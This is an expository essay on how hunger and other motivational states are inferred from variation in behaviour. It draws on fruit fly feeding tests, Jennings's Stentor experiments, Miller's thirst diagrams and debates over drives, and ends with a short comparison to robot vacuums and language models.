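# Inferring Hunger and Other Motivational States from Variation in Behaviour, in Animals and AI Systems

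## What does it mean to say that an animal or a machine is hungry?

Nobody can directly observe hunger in another creature. People infer it from what an animal does, and often from a difference in behaviour, such as when one animal eats while its neighbour, with the same food in front of it, does not. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what such an inference establishes, partly because "hungry" has several meanings.

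Suppose that an experimenter touches the same drop of sugar water to the mouthparts of fifty fruit flies. Twenty drink, and an observer says that those twenty are hungry. Versions of this test are common. *Cholecystokinin-like peptide mediates satiety by inhibiting sugar attraction* scored a fly 1 if it extended its proboscis (the feeding tube) and drank, and 0 if it did not. *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor* used a stricter version. The experimenters first offered each fly plain water and excluded every fly that responded, to avoid counting flies that were merely thirsty. They then offered sugar at rising concentrations and removed the drop before the fly could swallow. Both experiments recorded only whether each fly responded, and an observer who calls a fly hungry is interpreting that response.

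### Four meanings of "hungry"

The observer may mean that the drinkers have an energy deficit, a shortage that a chemist could measure without watching a fly eat. The chemist would still have to decide which energy reserves to measure. *The Drosophila foraging Gene Mediates Adult Plasticity and Gene–Environment Interactions* (Kent, Daskalchuk and colleagues, 2009) compared two inherited types of fruit fly, rovers and sitters. Well-fed rovers held almost twice as much energy in fat as well-fed sitters did, but about half as much in carbohydrates. Which type seemed depleted would therefore depend on whether the chemist measured only fat or only carbohydrates.

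The observer may instead be using "hungry" as shorthand for the behaviour itself, meaning that these flies drank and that flies like them tend to drink in such conditions. This use is legitimate, but it cannot explain the drinking, since "it drank because it was hungry" would then mean only "it drank because it was in a drinking phase".

A more ambitious claim is that the drinkers have an internal state with the causal role of hunger. A state's causal role consists of what brings it on, what it does while it lasts, and what ends it. The philosopher Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023) that hunger begins when the animal draws on stored energy and ends when that energy is adequately replenished. While it lasts, hunger motivates the animal to eat and makes food rewarding, so that the animal learns which actions led to food. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients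 in Behavior?* describes a set of responses to hunger that puts finding, capturing, defending and eating food ahead of other activities. Kanwal, Coddington and colleagues (2021) point out in *Internal State* that a starved fly may also eat food that it would otherwise find undesirable.

We make a functional attribution when we say that a fly has a state with this role, without claiming anything about whether the fly feels anything. Adolphs and Andler take the same approach to emotions in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018). They start from central states and their causal connections to behaviour and other cognitive states, and set conscious experience aside.

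Finally, the observer may mean that the drinkers feel hungry. Researchers differ most about this claim. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, most accept that animals respond adaptively to certain stimuli on the basis of internal states, but whether animals have conscious feelings is still much debated.

### Why evidence for one meaning does not carry over to the next

Hunger in one of the four senses often occurs without hunger in another, so establishing one does not provide most of the support for the next.

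The same movement can track recent feeding closely in one genus of hoverfly and hardly at all in another. *Limitations of learning in the proboscis reflex* reports tests on hoverflies from the field, using yellow spots instead of sugar. Among flies of the genus *Dasysyrphus*, 9% extended the proboscis just after capture and 84% did so after two hours without food. Among *Eristalis* flies, the figures were 98% and 100%, and they still responded after a meal of pollen. *Episyrphus balteatus* did not respond at any stage. Two hours without food is not a measured deficit, and some of these flies may have had ample reserves throughout.

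An animal or a person can also be hungry without eating. Matthen describes a man who has had only coffee since seven in the morning. At one o'clock he wants to eat but is due at a doctoral examination, so he puts off eating. In another version, he is so absorbed in a difficult paper that he does not notice his hunger and again does not eat. An observer who counted meals would score him 0 both times. Some of the thirty flies that refused the sugar could likewise have been hungry, if something else influenced their behaviour more strongly.

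An animal may also be hungry while its energy reserves are still sufficient. Matthen argues that animals regulate energy in anticipation of a shortage, much as they curl up in cold air before their body temperature has fallen.

The step from a functional state to a feeling is the hardest to assess. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* treats conscious feeling as one component of an emotional state, alongside physiology, behaviour and others, and holds that these components often act together but can operate at least partly independently. If hunger has the same structure, a fly could have the functional state without the feeling. But Matthen takes the case of the absorbed reader to show that, in people, hunger leads to eating through awareness of the hunger. If he is right, awareness is part of the causal role of human hunger, and a fly without it would have a state that plays only part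 of that role. There may then be no state that is the same as ours but lacks the feeling. A functional attribution to a fly should therefore specify which causes and effects it covers.

### Motivational state and drive

Hunger in the functional sense is the standard example of a motivational state. A motivational state is a changeable internal condition that alters how an agent responds to the same situation and directs it towards some outcomes over others. A gene that makes a fly fond of sugar all its life doesn't qualify, because it is not a changeable condition. Cold that slows all of a fly's movements doesn't qualify either, because it changes the fly's responses without directing it towards anything. Neuroscientists often use the broader term "internal state". Kanwal and colleagues call the existing definition of that term "fluid and ill-defined", and use it for all the activity in cells,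 metabolism and larger systems that modifies how body and brain represent and communicate sensory information.

A drive is a motivational state thought to arise from a need and to push the agent to reduce that need. To call a state a drive is therefore to offer a theory of where the motivation comes from, and that theory can be wrong in a given case even though the motivation is real. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, used motivation as the general term for what energizes behaviour and gives it continuity and direction, and treated drive as one hypothesis about how that happens. He described rats that could reach food by a short, direct path but very often chose a longer, variable one that involved a search. Something moved them to search, but the need for food does not explain the detour. The deficit, the drive and the motivational state are therefore separate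 claims about the fifty flies: the body is short of something, the shortage is pushing the fly to correct it, and some changeable condition is steering the fly towards sugar.

### A summary or a thing that exists?

Scientists often explain behaviour with an intervening variable, a quantity that links observed causes to observed behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that psychologists used such quantities in two different ways, and proposed keeping the name "intervening variable" for only one of them.

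The flies can illustrate it. Let *h* be the hours since a fly last ate its fill and *c* the concentration of the sugar. Suppose that the chance of drinking turns out to depend on both:

P(drink) = F(*h*, *c*)

If *h* affects drinking only through some quantity *g*(*h*), the experimenter can write *H* = *g*(*h*), call *H* "hunger", and restate the law as P(drink) = G(*H*, *c*). This adds nothing to the law, so anyone who accepts the law must also accept *H*. Because *H* is a name for part of the equation, asking whether *H* exists is only asking whether the equation fits. *H* is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's strict sense, and the only test they allowed for introducing one was convenience. They took a published equation for the strength of a learned habit, with four measured quantities in it, and pointed out that a theorist could group its terms into 15 alternative sets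 of intervening variables, all equivalent, so no data could support one set over another.

Suppose instead that "hunger" refers to a process inside the fly, such as a chemical signal that builds up between meals and makes the taste cells more sensitive to sugar. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this kind of concept a hypothetical construct. It has "surplus meaning", their term for content that goes beyond the observed regularities, so a claim about it can be false even when the equation fits perfectly. They compared it with electricity, where a wire's resistance describes how much current a given voltage produces, while an electron is supposed to be an entity of some sort. A physicist can derive the law relating a gas's pressure and volume from the theory that the gas consists of small moving particles, but can't deduce the particles from the law.

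They had no objection to unobserved entities, but they worried that a term introduced to summarise behaviour could come to refer to such an entity without anyone saying so. Their example was Freud's libido, which may begin as a general name for sexual needs and is later said to flow, get dammed up and turn into anxiety. The same can happen with "hunger" when an observer defines it by a fly's drinking and later describes it as "building up" in the fly until the fly must drink.

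A functional attribution is a hypothetical construct, though it leaves open what the state is made of. It claims that something in the fly carries the influence of the missed meals to the drinking, and that changing this something would change the drinking. This could be false even if the law holds, because several unconnected processes might happen to change together as the hours pass. One could argue that a functional attribution is only a summary, since MacCorquodale and Meehl themselves counted a "state" as an intervening variable if the theorist specifies nothing except what produces it and how it affects responses. But the claim that something in the fly connects the two adds a little more than that. Hebb thought that for many concepts the distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs was "relative, not absolute". Hunger is one such concept, because the word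 can gain surplus meaning gradually as a researcher commits to more about the mechanism.

### Three kinds of variation

Behaviour can vary in three ways. Between-individual variation is how one fly differs from another. Within-individual variation is how one fly differs from one time to another. Variation between experimental conditions is the differences that go with something the experimenter changed, such as whether the flies had food beforehand.

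Fruit flies show all three kinds of variation. Rovers extend the proboscis to sugar more readily than sitters, and that difference is inherited. Foraging also changes "over time within single individuals", as Sokolowski and co-workers note in *Abstracts of the Fifth International Symposium on Molecular Insect Science*. Kent and colleagues varied the experimental conditions, comparing well-fed with food-deprived flies. They found that the kinds of variation interact, since feeding changed the rovers' tendency to leave a food source more than the sitters'.

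The imaginary observer has seen each fly only once, and so cannot distinguish differences between flies from changes within each fly. Suppose the fifty flies are a random sample from a large stock, each fly has its own chance of drinking on any given day, and whether it drinks one day does not affect whether it drinks the next. Here are three stocks that could have supplied them.

| Stock | Each fly's daily chance of drinking | Variance between flies | Variance within flies | Expected drinkers out of 50 on day one | Of 20 such drinkers, expected to drink again on day two |
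|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 for 40% of flies, 0 for the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixed | 0.7 for half, 0.1 for half | 0.09 | 0.15 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Changeable | 0.4 for every fly | 0 | 0.24 | 20 | 8 |

In the fixed stock, some flies drink sugar throughout their lives and the others never do. In the changeable stock, all flies are alike, and which ones drink today depends on their current state or on luck. In all three stocks, a randomly chosen fly has a 0.4 chance of drinking, so any given number of drinkers is equally likely in each. A single round of testing therefore cannot distinguish the stocks, whether it includes fifty flies or five thousand. Testing the same flies again on a second day does help, because the expected number of repeat drinkers differs between the stocks.

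*Challenges in measuring individual differences of brain function* describes a simulation of ten individuals whose true scores were known. Because each individual's measurements varied, two rounds of sampling gave different results for how the individuals differed. With repeated tests, researchers can estimate how much of the variation is between individuals and how much is within them. *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* gives the example of a study that tested 24 zebrafish in six trials each. The repeatability of the time a fish spent in the middle of its tank was 0.56, which means roughly that a little over half the variation was between fish and the rest was within individual fish.

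A motivational state is changeable by definition, so the fixed stock gives no evidence of one. The changeable stock may be hungry, but its record does not show that it is, because a fly that drank at random would leave the same record.

### What depends on the answer

The four meanings have practical consequences in animal welfare. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of pigs on farm* describes "prolonged hunger" as a craving or urgent need for food, accompanied by a negative affective state (an unpleasant feeling or mood), that eventually weakens the animal because its metabolic requirements are not met. Experts classified prolonged hunger as highly relevant for sows, piglets and boars in several kinds of housing. The description combines a motivational state, a feeling and a deficit. An inspector who checks only body condition could therefore pass a pig that has adequate reserves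 but craves food all day. An inspector who watches only for eager feeding could mistake a greedy pig for a deprived one.

The simplest machine case is a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery reading falls below a threshold. The low charge is a deficit, and the reading plays a small part of hunger's causal role. If the sensor fails, the reading no longer tracks the charge, so the robot may run out of power without turning back or return to the dock with a full battery. An engineer can check all this in the program, but cannot tell from it whether the robot feels anything.

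Language models, the AI systems that produce text, are harder to interpret because nobody wrote such a threshold into them. Given the same task several times, a model may work at it for a long time in one run and give up early in another. A developer who says that the persistent run "wanted" to finish may only be summarizing what it did, which gives no grounds for expecting the same persistence on a different task. If the developer means that a changeable condition inside the system was directing it towards finishing, the claim also applies to new tasks, including ones where someone would like the system to stop. Two runs of one model share the same trained network, so a difference between them cannot be a lasting one like that between rovers and sitters. But a run that keeps no memory of earlier ones is also unlike a fly on its second day, so anyone looking for a state that rises and falls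 within one individual has to look within a single long run.

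## Why does variable behaviour suggest an internal state at all?

Suppose a fly refuses a drop of sugar water in the morning and drinks an identical drop in the afternoon. An observer who says the fly has become hungry is reasoning that something other than the situation must have changed, because the situation was the same both times and the response was different.

We can write the argument out by treating the response as depending on four things:

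response = f(*s*, *u*, *x*, *e*)

Here *s* is everything about the situation that the observer has checked, *u* is everything outside the animal that the observer has missed, *x* is the animal's internal condition and *e* is chance. If *s* stays the same and the response changes, at least one of *u*, *x* and *e* must have changed, but this doesn't establish that the animal is hungry. The room may have warmed up by the afternoon (*u*), the fly may have gone six hours without food (*x*), or it may drink on four occasions out of ten at random (*e*). An observer who wants to conclude that the fly's internal condition changed needs some reason to rule out the warmer room and chance.

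Even a change in *x* may not be a change in hunger, since *x* also includes tiredness, injury and age. The line between *x* and *e* isn't sharp, because chance events happen inside animals too. For example, a momentary chance event in one nerve cell's molecules might start a fly drinking. A state lasts long enough to affect more than one response, so it can be detected from a long record of behaviour but not from a single response.

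### Jennings's experiments on *Stentor*

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings built a theory of behaviour on this argument at the start of the twentieth century. He worked on single-celled organisms. *General Physiology, Experimental Psychology, and Evolutionism* (Schloegel and Schmidgen, 2002) describes how both physiologists and psychologists had taken up the study of these organisms by then. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel had claimed that every cell has a psyche. Jennings, however, thought that nobody could verify claims about consciousness in animals, and he set out to explain their behaviour without making any.

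Jennings (1906), in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, asked whether one individual always responds to a stimulus in the same way when conditions don't change. He needed to follow one animal continuously rather than compare several, since even genetically identical animals can differ by chance. He chose *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped single cell, because it stays put. It fixes its narrow end to a water plant or a bit of debris, surrounds its lower half with a tube of mucus, and draws in food by beating the cilia (tiny hairs) around its wide end.

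Jennings first aimed a fine jet of water at the wide end. The cell snapped back into its tube and stretched out again about half a minute later. When he repeated the jet, the cell did not contract. He considered whether it was tired, but a stronger stimulus could make a cell contract every time for an hour or more, so a single contraction had hardly exhausted it. When he tapped a cell repeatedly with a fine glass rod, it stopped contracting and began to bend into new positions, so it could still detect the taps.

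He then tried a dense cloud of carmine, a red dye whose fine grains interfere with feeding. At first the cell swallowed the grains. Then it bent to one side, usually more than once. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, which threw them off. If that failed too, it contracted into its tube. When it came out half a minute later and met the carmine again, it contracted at once instead of repeating the earlier responses. It kept doing this for ten or fifteen minutes, staying in the tube a little longer each time. Finally it contracted so violently that its foot came loose, and it swam away and built a new tube elsewhere.

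Chance is a poor explanation for such a series if the series recurs. Leaving the tube has to come last, but the other three responses could come in six orders. If all six were equally likely, one cell would follow Jennings's order one time in six, and five cells in a row would all follow it one time in 7,776. But Jennings gave no number of cells when he described the series, and he noted that cells sometimes skipped a step or changed the order.

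### From responses to "physiological states"

Jennings reasoned that the cell's "physiological state" must have changed, because the carmine and the other external conditions had stayed the same and he could see no change in the cell's structure. The cell had responded to carmine in five ways, counting its initial lack of response, so he thought he had to assume at least five such states. Two years earlier, in *Contributions to the Study of the Behavior of Lower Organisms* (1904), he had counted at least six.

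The number of states matters little, because the only evidence for each one was the response that went with it, and anyone who divides the responses more finely will count more states. Saying that a cell contracted because it was in its contracting state explains no more than saying that a fly drank because it was in a drinking phase.

The cell's behaviour after its first contraction is much better evidence. It had stretched out again, its cilia were beating as they had at the start, and the carmine was the same, but now it contracted immediately. The difference came from its earlier encounter with the carmine. Since that encounter was over, it could affect the cell only through a lasting change, either in the cell or in the water around it. Jennings thought the change was in the cell. He proposed that after one state has repeatedly led to another through a series of steps, it comes to lead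 to that other state almost at once.

He also observed that the series stopped whenever the irritation did, and that several other chemicals set off a similar series. These observations make it reasonable to say that the cell's condition directed it towards an outcome, getting rid of the irritation, as a motivational state should, but not that the condition was hunger.

Jennings also described cases closer to hunger. In uniform conditions, a well-fed sea anemone stays where it is, while a starved one moves across the bottom. A hungry anemone also accepts things that a fed one rejects or ignores. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled swimmer, contains green bodies that produce oxygen in the light. It swims readily into dark areas when the water holds plenty of oxygen, but turns back at the edge of the dark when the oxygen is nearly gone. Its colourless relative *Paramecium caudatum* gains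 no oxygen from light and does not avoid the dark. So the behaviour changes with a shortage, and only in the species that light would help, which chance would not explain. But oxygen was running out in the water as well as in the cell, so *P. bursaria* might have been responding directly to the water.

Jennings wrote that if an Amoeba were a large animal that people met in daily life, they would credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire, "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". If it were as large as a whale, he thought, treating it as having such states might save a person's life. He was describing what people would find natural and useful, and he added that none of this could demonstrate consciousness in an Amoeba. Usefulness also doesn't settle whether the attribution respects Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental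 faculty when a lower one is enough.

### Loeb's forced movements

The physiologist Jacques Loeb championed a theory that left much less room for internal states. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* traces it to the study of plants, some of which turn their leaves until light falls on them evenly, a movement botanists called a tropism. Loeb and his students argued that many animal movements were also reactions to light, gravity, an electric current or some other force acting unequally on the body.

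Jennings described the proposed mechanism, which the German physiologist Max Verworn also accepted. It explains how a cell could swim towards or away from light without wanting light or darkness. Light from the left makes the cilia on the left side beat harder than those on the right, so the cell swings to the right until the light affects both sides equally. Its ordinary forward swimming then carries it away from the light. If light weakens the beat instead, the cell swings towards the light and swims to it.

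In its strongest form, this theory also explains much apparent variation. If two identical cells are in a beam of light from the east, one facing north and the other south, the light strikes the first on its right side and the second on its left, so they turn in opposite directions. An observer who noted only that the light was on might wonder what differs inside them. A follower of Loeb could reasonably ask Jennings to rule out all such differences in stimulus before proposing an internal state that nobody had observed.

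Jennings replied by watching individual cells closely. He heated one end of a trough containing *Oxytricha*, another single-celled swimmer. Each cell backed up, turned to its right and swam off, repeating this until it happened to head for cooler water, rather than swinging smoothly away from the heat. In *Stentor* too, the same cilia moved in the same way whichever side he stimulated. Electric current was a partial exception. It made the cilia on the two halves of a *Paramecium* beat in opposite directions, and the cell turned much as the tropism theory predicts. Jennings accepted this result but objected to treating it as typical, since these organisms never meet such a current in nature.

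A cell that always turns right counts against the tropism theory, but it is not evidence for an internal state, because a fixed structure would have the same effect. Jennings's better evidence was that single animals varied in their behaviour, including *Stentor* and a flatworm that responded differently when he stimulated the same part of its body under the same conditions. Loeb's side could not rule out such variation with experiments on direction alone, because moving the lamp without changing how long the animal has gone without food does not test whether food matters.

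Like Loeb, Jennings wanted mechanistic explanations, and he found no evidence that a final aim guides an organism. The two disagreed about how much of the mechanism an experimenter could leave out.

### The *Stentor* experiments repeated

Later researchers came to believe that nobody could reproduce the carmine experiment. Reynierse and Walsh had tried, but they could not obtain *Stentor roeselii*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, a species that prefers to swim freely and soon did so when the carmine arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to *S. roeselii* and filmed 70 cells. Carmine rarely worked for them either. They had more success releasing pulses of tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison, from a fine needle near the cell.

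They saw every response that Jennings had described, but few cells went through the whole series. One cell only changed the beat of its cilia. Another contracted 20 times after a single pulse. A third contracted after each of 13 pulses and never detached.

Because of these differences, Dexter and colleagues tested whether the responses tended to come in a certain order. They counted bending and ciliary changes together, since the two often happened at once. Of the 44 cells that showed one of these milder responses and also contracted, 40 showed the milder response first. If both orders were equally likely, the expected number would be 22, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so 40 is 5.4 standard deviations above chance. An overlapping group of 44 cells detached. All of them had contracted before they detached, and 30 had also bent or changed their ciliary beat. The 44 out of 44 is weaker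 evidence of an order than it looks, because all but one of the 70 cells contracted at some point, so a contraction was likely to come before detachment anyway.

The result for the milder responses makes it unlikely that the order arose by chance. An unnoticed external difference is harder to rule out. In one rare instance, a single pulse reached two cells and they responded differently, which suggests that the pulse alone did not determine the response. The number of contractions also varied from day to day, but differences that large would arise about 11% of the time even if the day had no effect. The researchers called the evidence for an effect of the day's conditions borderline.

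A bigger worry is that the stimulus may have changed. The experimenters waited until each cell seemed to have settled before giving the next pulse, rather than following a fixed schedule. They acknowledged that a cell might have been reacting to azide accumulated over several pulses. If a small dose causes bending and a larger one causes contraction, a rising dose would produce the series in a cell whose own condition had not changed. An experimenter could check this by moving a fresh cell into the same water as an experienced one and giving both the same pulse.

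Chance also turned up in a place where Jennings's account would not lead one to expect it. After each contraction, a cell either stayed attached or left. The share of cells still attached after *k* contractions closely followed the curve

(1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* = 0.50

so about half the cells left after the first contraction, half of the remainder after the second, and so on. Dexter and colleagues compared this to tossing a fair coin. If irritation built up inside the cell until it had to leave, one would expect the chance of leaving to rise with each contraction, and on this curve it doesn't. But the curve describes the group. The cells that were easiest to dislodge may have left early, and their departure could have hidden a rising tendency in the cells that stayed.

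Research on related cells has looked for changes of state more directly. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reviews experiments in which researchers found discrete changes in the state of *Stentor* cells as they learned to ignore a harmless mechanical stimulus. *Switching of behavioral modes and their modulation by a geometrical cue* examines how *Stentor coeruleus* is affected by the shape of the space around it, another condition that an observer might forget to keep constant.

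The review also reports that when two cells of the slime mould *Physarum* fuse, a learned response can pass from one to the other. An overlooked feature of the surroundings could hardly explain this, so whatever carries the effect of past experience is very probably inside the cell.

### Is variable behaviour a sign of mind?

Some psychologists of the period went further and treated variable behaviour as a sign of consciousness. Robert Yerkes listed six signs in roughly increasing order of importance. The last was variability of reaction, which he called "initiative". The psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn discussed his list and the reasoning behind such signs in the 1917 edition of *The Animal Mind*, parts of which Joel Katzav reproduced in *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* (2023).

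Washburn thought that if a simple animal always reacted in exactly the same way, that would be some reason to think it unconscious. In people, digestion and circulation vary little and normally go on without awareness, and actions that once needed attention tend to become both uniform and unconscious with practice. She added that observers are bad at establishing uniformity, because closer study keeps revealing variation in reactions that had looked mechanical.

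She refused to infer a mind from variation. People are clear-headed on some days and sluggish on others because of the condition of their bodies, and they often find nothing in their thoughts to explain the difference. Any machine as complicated as an animal would work irregularly, whether or not it had a mind.

If uniform behaviour is evidence against consciousness, then variable behaviour must be evidence for it, but that evidence can be very weak. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the systems we examine are conscious, and that 99% of the conscious ones and 90% of the others behave variably. Learning that a system behaves variably then raises the probability that it is conscious from 50% to about 52%, while learning that it is perfectly uniform lowers it to about 9%. Similarly, if an animal responded to food identically however long it had fasted, we would have good reason to doubt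 that it ever got hungry, but variation alone would be very weak evidence that it did.

Washburn therefore considered a narrower test, favoured by George Romanes, Lloyd Morgan and Loeb, of whether behaviour changes as a result of the individual's own experience. Jennings thought that the changes in *Stentor* resembled learning in this sense, though they seemed to last only a short time. Washburn found the test too loose, because the wood of a violin also responds differently to the strings after ten years of playing, and a steel rail may snap after years of pounding by wheels. She thought that only very rapid learning, of the kind that seems to require remembering an idea, pointed clearly to consciousness, and that the absence of such learning proved nothing, since cats and dogs often learn slowly.

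A die lands on different numbers from one throw to the next, and nobody supposes that its condition has changed in between. If it landed on six more often the longer it had lain in the sun, people might suspect that someone had hidden wax inside, which softened and shifted as the die warmed up. The position of the wax would be a changeable internal state that explained the throws, even though the die has no mind.

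## When does one hidden state explain behaviour better than many separate causes?

If rats drink more the longer they have gone without water, an observer can record that fact without mentioning thirst. Adding thirst as a hidden state between water deprivation and drinking makes the explanation longer and predicts nothing new. A hidden state becomes more useful when several causes have several effects.

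The American psychologist Neal Miller made this argument in 1959, using thirst in rats as his example. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or giving it salt. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar that delivers water, or how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water. If each cause acts directly on each measure, a diagram needs nine arrows. If all three causes act through thirst, it needs only six, three leading into thirst and three leading out.

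If each of *m* causes directly affects each of *n* measures, a causal diagram needs *m* × *n* arrows. If the causes all act through one hidden state, it needs *m* + *n*. With ten causes and ten measures, the hidden state reduces the number of arrows from 100 to 20. With two of each, both diagrams have four arrows, and with one of each, the hidden state adds an arrow.

### What the six arrows predict

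A tidier diagram isn't more likely to be true just because it is tidier. The better argument for Miller's diagram is that it rules out results that the nine-arrow diagram allows. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every effect is proportional to its cause. The six-arrow diagram then amounts to

*T* = *c*₁(hours without water) + *c*₂(dry food) + *c*₃(salt)

measure *j* = *a*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ*T*

where *T* is thirst, *a*ⱼ is the baseline for each measure and *d*ⱼ is how strongly thirst affects it. If a gram of salt raises drinking by as much as six hours without water, it must also raise bar pressing by as much as six hours without water, and the same goes for tolerance of quinine. An experimenter who has tested salt only on drinking can therefore predict its effect on the other two measures. With nine separate arrows, salt could equal six hours for drinking and one hour for bar pressing.

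This also answers MacCorquodale and Meehl's point that an intervening variable may only rename part of an equation, because it is an empirical claim about rats, which could be false, that the same *T* works for all three measures.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has explained why such economy can matter for prediction. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, uses a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed that one can estimate how well a model will predict new data with the score

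log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of quantities that the modeller has to estimate from the data. A model with more adjustable quantities fits old data better, partly by fitting accidents that won't recur, and subtracting *k* corrects for this. Miller's nine arrows need nine such quantities. His six need only five, because the unit of thirst is arbitrary and one of the six numbers can be set to 1. Both versions also need the same three baselines. The nine-arrow model thus has four extra quantities, and it gets the better score only if it makes the data more than about 55 times as probable (*e*⁴).

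Simplicity here depends on the number of adjustable quantities, which Sober points out needn't match the number of causes. In one of his examples, any number of genes can affect an animal's survival, but the model has only two adjustable quantities because every gene has the same effect. So the simplification in Miller's diagram depends on the effects its arrows represent as well as the number of arrows.

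### Miller's disagreeing measures

Miller already had evidence that such measures could give conflicting results. Earlier researchers had found that damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, made rats fat. According to *Ingestive Classics*, published by SSIB, a society for research on eating and drinking, the damaged rats began eating more within minutes of the anaesthetic wearing off. Anyone who measured hunger by food eaten would have said that the damage made them hungrier.

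Miller, Bailey and Stevenson tested in 1950 whether the damaged rats were hungrier. If they were, they should also have worked harder for food and put up with more to get it. They ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but they pressed a bar for it less, and they ate less when they had to lift a weighted lid or when the food contained quinine. A fat rat may find any work harder, which could explain the results with the bar and the lid, but not the result with quinine, because eating bitter food takes no extra effort.

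No single level of hunger fits these results, since the eating would require more hunger than normal rats have and the other measures would require less. The damage must have affected at least one of the measures without acting through hunger. In the title of their paper, Miller and his colleagues interpreted the results as decreased "hunger" but increased food intake. Another interpretation is that the damage didn't change hunger but weakened whatever normally ends a meal, though that wouldn't explain why the rats worked less.

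In 1955 Miller published a paper on the "shortcomings of food consumption as a measure of hunger", and a year later he recommended using a variety of measures to test how drugs affect motivation. Food consumption is a poor measure because the size of a meal depends on when the animal stops as well as on how much it wanted to start, and a rat's stomach limits what it can eat at one sitting, however long it has fasted. A thirsty rat also eats less dry food, so an experimenter might mistake its thirst for a lack of hunger.

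Some disagreements between measures are less serious. *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats* compares two ways of finding the weakest sugar solution that rats prefer to water. When rats chose between two bottles, the threshold was about 0.2% sugar for hungry rats and about 0.4% for rats that had not been deprived of food. When rats had to press a bar, the thresholds were considerably higher, but hunger lowered them too. One state could easily produce both results, because pressing a bar takes effort and very weak sugar may not be enough to motivate it. The results for thirsty rats are harder to explain. They did not press more for sugar than for plain water, although an earlier bottle test had found that thirsty rats preferred sugar once it reached 1.2%.

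### Hinde's case against unitary drives

The British zoologist Robert Hinde attacked the idea of unitary drives in the same year that Miller published his diagram. A drive is supposed to start a behaviour, strengthen it, direct it and end it when the need is met. Hinde objected that these effects may have separate causes, and that using one name for all of them makes it easy to assume they share a single cause. He thought the concept of a drive might be useful early in research but would hinder detailed analysis of the behaviour.

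He relied partly on the weak correlations between different measures of the same supposed drive, including measures of thirst, and also on how behaviour ends. Some students of animal behaviour had pictured a drive as a kind of energy that built up and was then used up in a final act, such as eating. During the 1950s Hinde and others found that many sequences end because the animal meets a particular pattern of stimulation. On this view, a bird stops building because of what it sees and feels of the finished nest, and its urge to build need not have run out.

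The point about endings is a convincing objection to the energy picture, but Miller's diagram requires only that the causes act through one quantity, whatever raises or lowers it. The weak correlations challenge the diagram more directly, but less than they seem to, because each measure also has causes of its own. These weaken its correlation with the others even when the same state influences them all. An example below quantifies this effect.

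### Hull's general drive

Miller's diagram gives thirst a variable of its own. In 1943 Clark Hull, an American learning theorist, had proposed a single drive, *D*, to which every need contributes. In his theory the tendency to respond is roughly the strength of the habit multiplied by *D*, so a rat with a strong habit and no drive does not respond. Young and Brown explain in *Drives* how Hull accounted for the difference between a hungry rat and a thirsty one. *D* strengthens whatever responses are under way, but each need also produces its own drive stimuli, such as the sensations of an empty stomach, and these strengthen only the responses relevant to that need.

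Hull's *D* energizes behaviour without directing it, so it is not hunger or any other motivational state. Hull's theory predicts that a need will invigorate even habits unrelated to it. Thirst, for example, should make a rat run faster along a route it learned for food.

Critics replied that the drive stimuli could explain behaviour without a separate drive. Edwin Guthrie argued that a full bladder produces a persistent stimulus and that nothing is gained by calling the stimulus a drive. William Estes thought that ordinary principles about stimuli could explain why animals select one response over another. Robert Bolles wrote in 1958 that psychologists resorted to drive because they didn't know enough about the stimuli. Hull's theory was also vague where it most needed to be exact. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* notes that he stated the laws connecting *D* with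 deprivation only "somewhat casually", as in *D* = *f*(*h*), and left others to fill in the details. If nobody knows how much *D* a day without food produces, the theory can fit almost any result.

As psychologists came to doubt *D*, a related idea, arousal, survived. Hebb did not use drive in his 1949 book, but he changed his mind when physiologists described a network in the brainstem that excites the whole cortex. Signals from the senses reach the cortex by direct routes, which carry information, and through this network, which carries no specific information but keeps the cortex active enough to use what arrives by the direct routes. Hebb identified general drive with this arousal of the cortex. Unlike Hull's *D*, arousal has a physical basis that researchers can record, for instance as a change in brain waves, and it can occur without a bodily deficit.

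General arousal can explain some of the same behaviour as hunger. An alarmed rat may press a bar and run down an alley faster, so a rise in both speeds doesn't necessarily mean that it wants food more.

### Skinner's objection

B. F. Skinner thought psychologists should leave inner states out of their explanations of behaviour. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he accepted that such states might exist but said they were irrelevant to the analysis he wanted. Suppose deprivation produces a state and the state produces drinking. If both links are lawful, then deprivation and drinking are lawfully related too, and a psychologist can study that relation directly. Anyone who wants to change the drinking still has to change the deprivation. Skinner wrote that facts about the inner state may clarify this relation but "can in no way alter it" (quoted in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive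 science).

Skinner's objection to hidden states holds for a simple chain from stimulus to response. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, compares three models of one stimulus and one response, with two, one or no hidden variables between them. An observer cannot tell the three apart from data on how often the response follows the stimulus. So the observer who records only how many hours each of fifty flies has gone without food and whether it drinks has no evidence against Skinner's objection.

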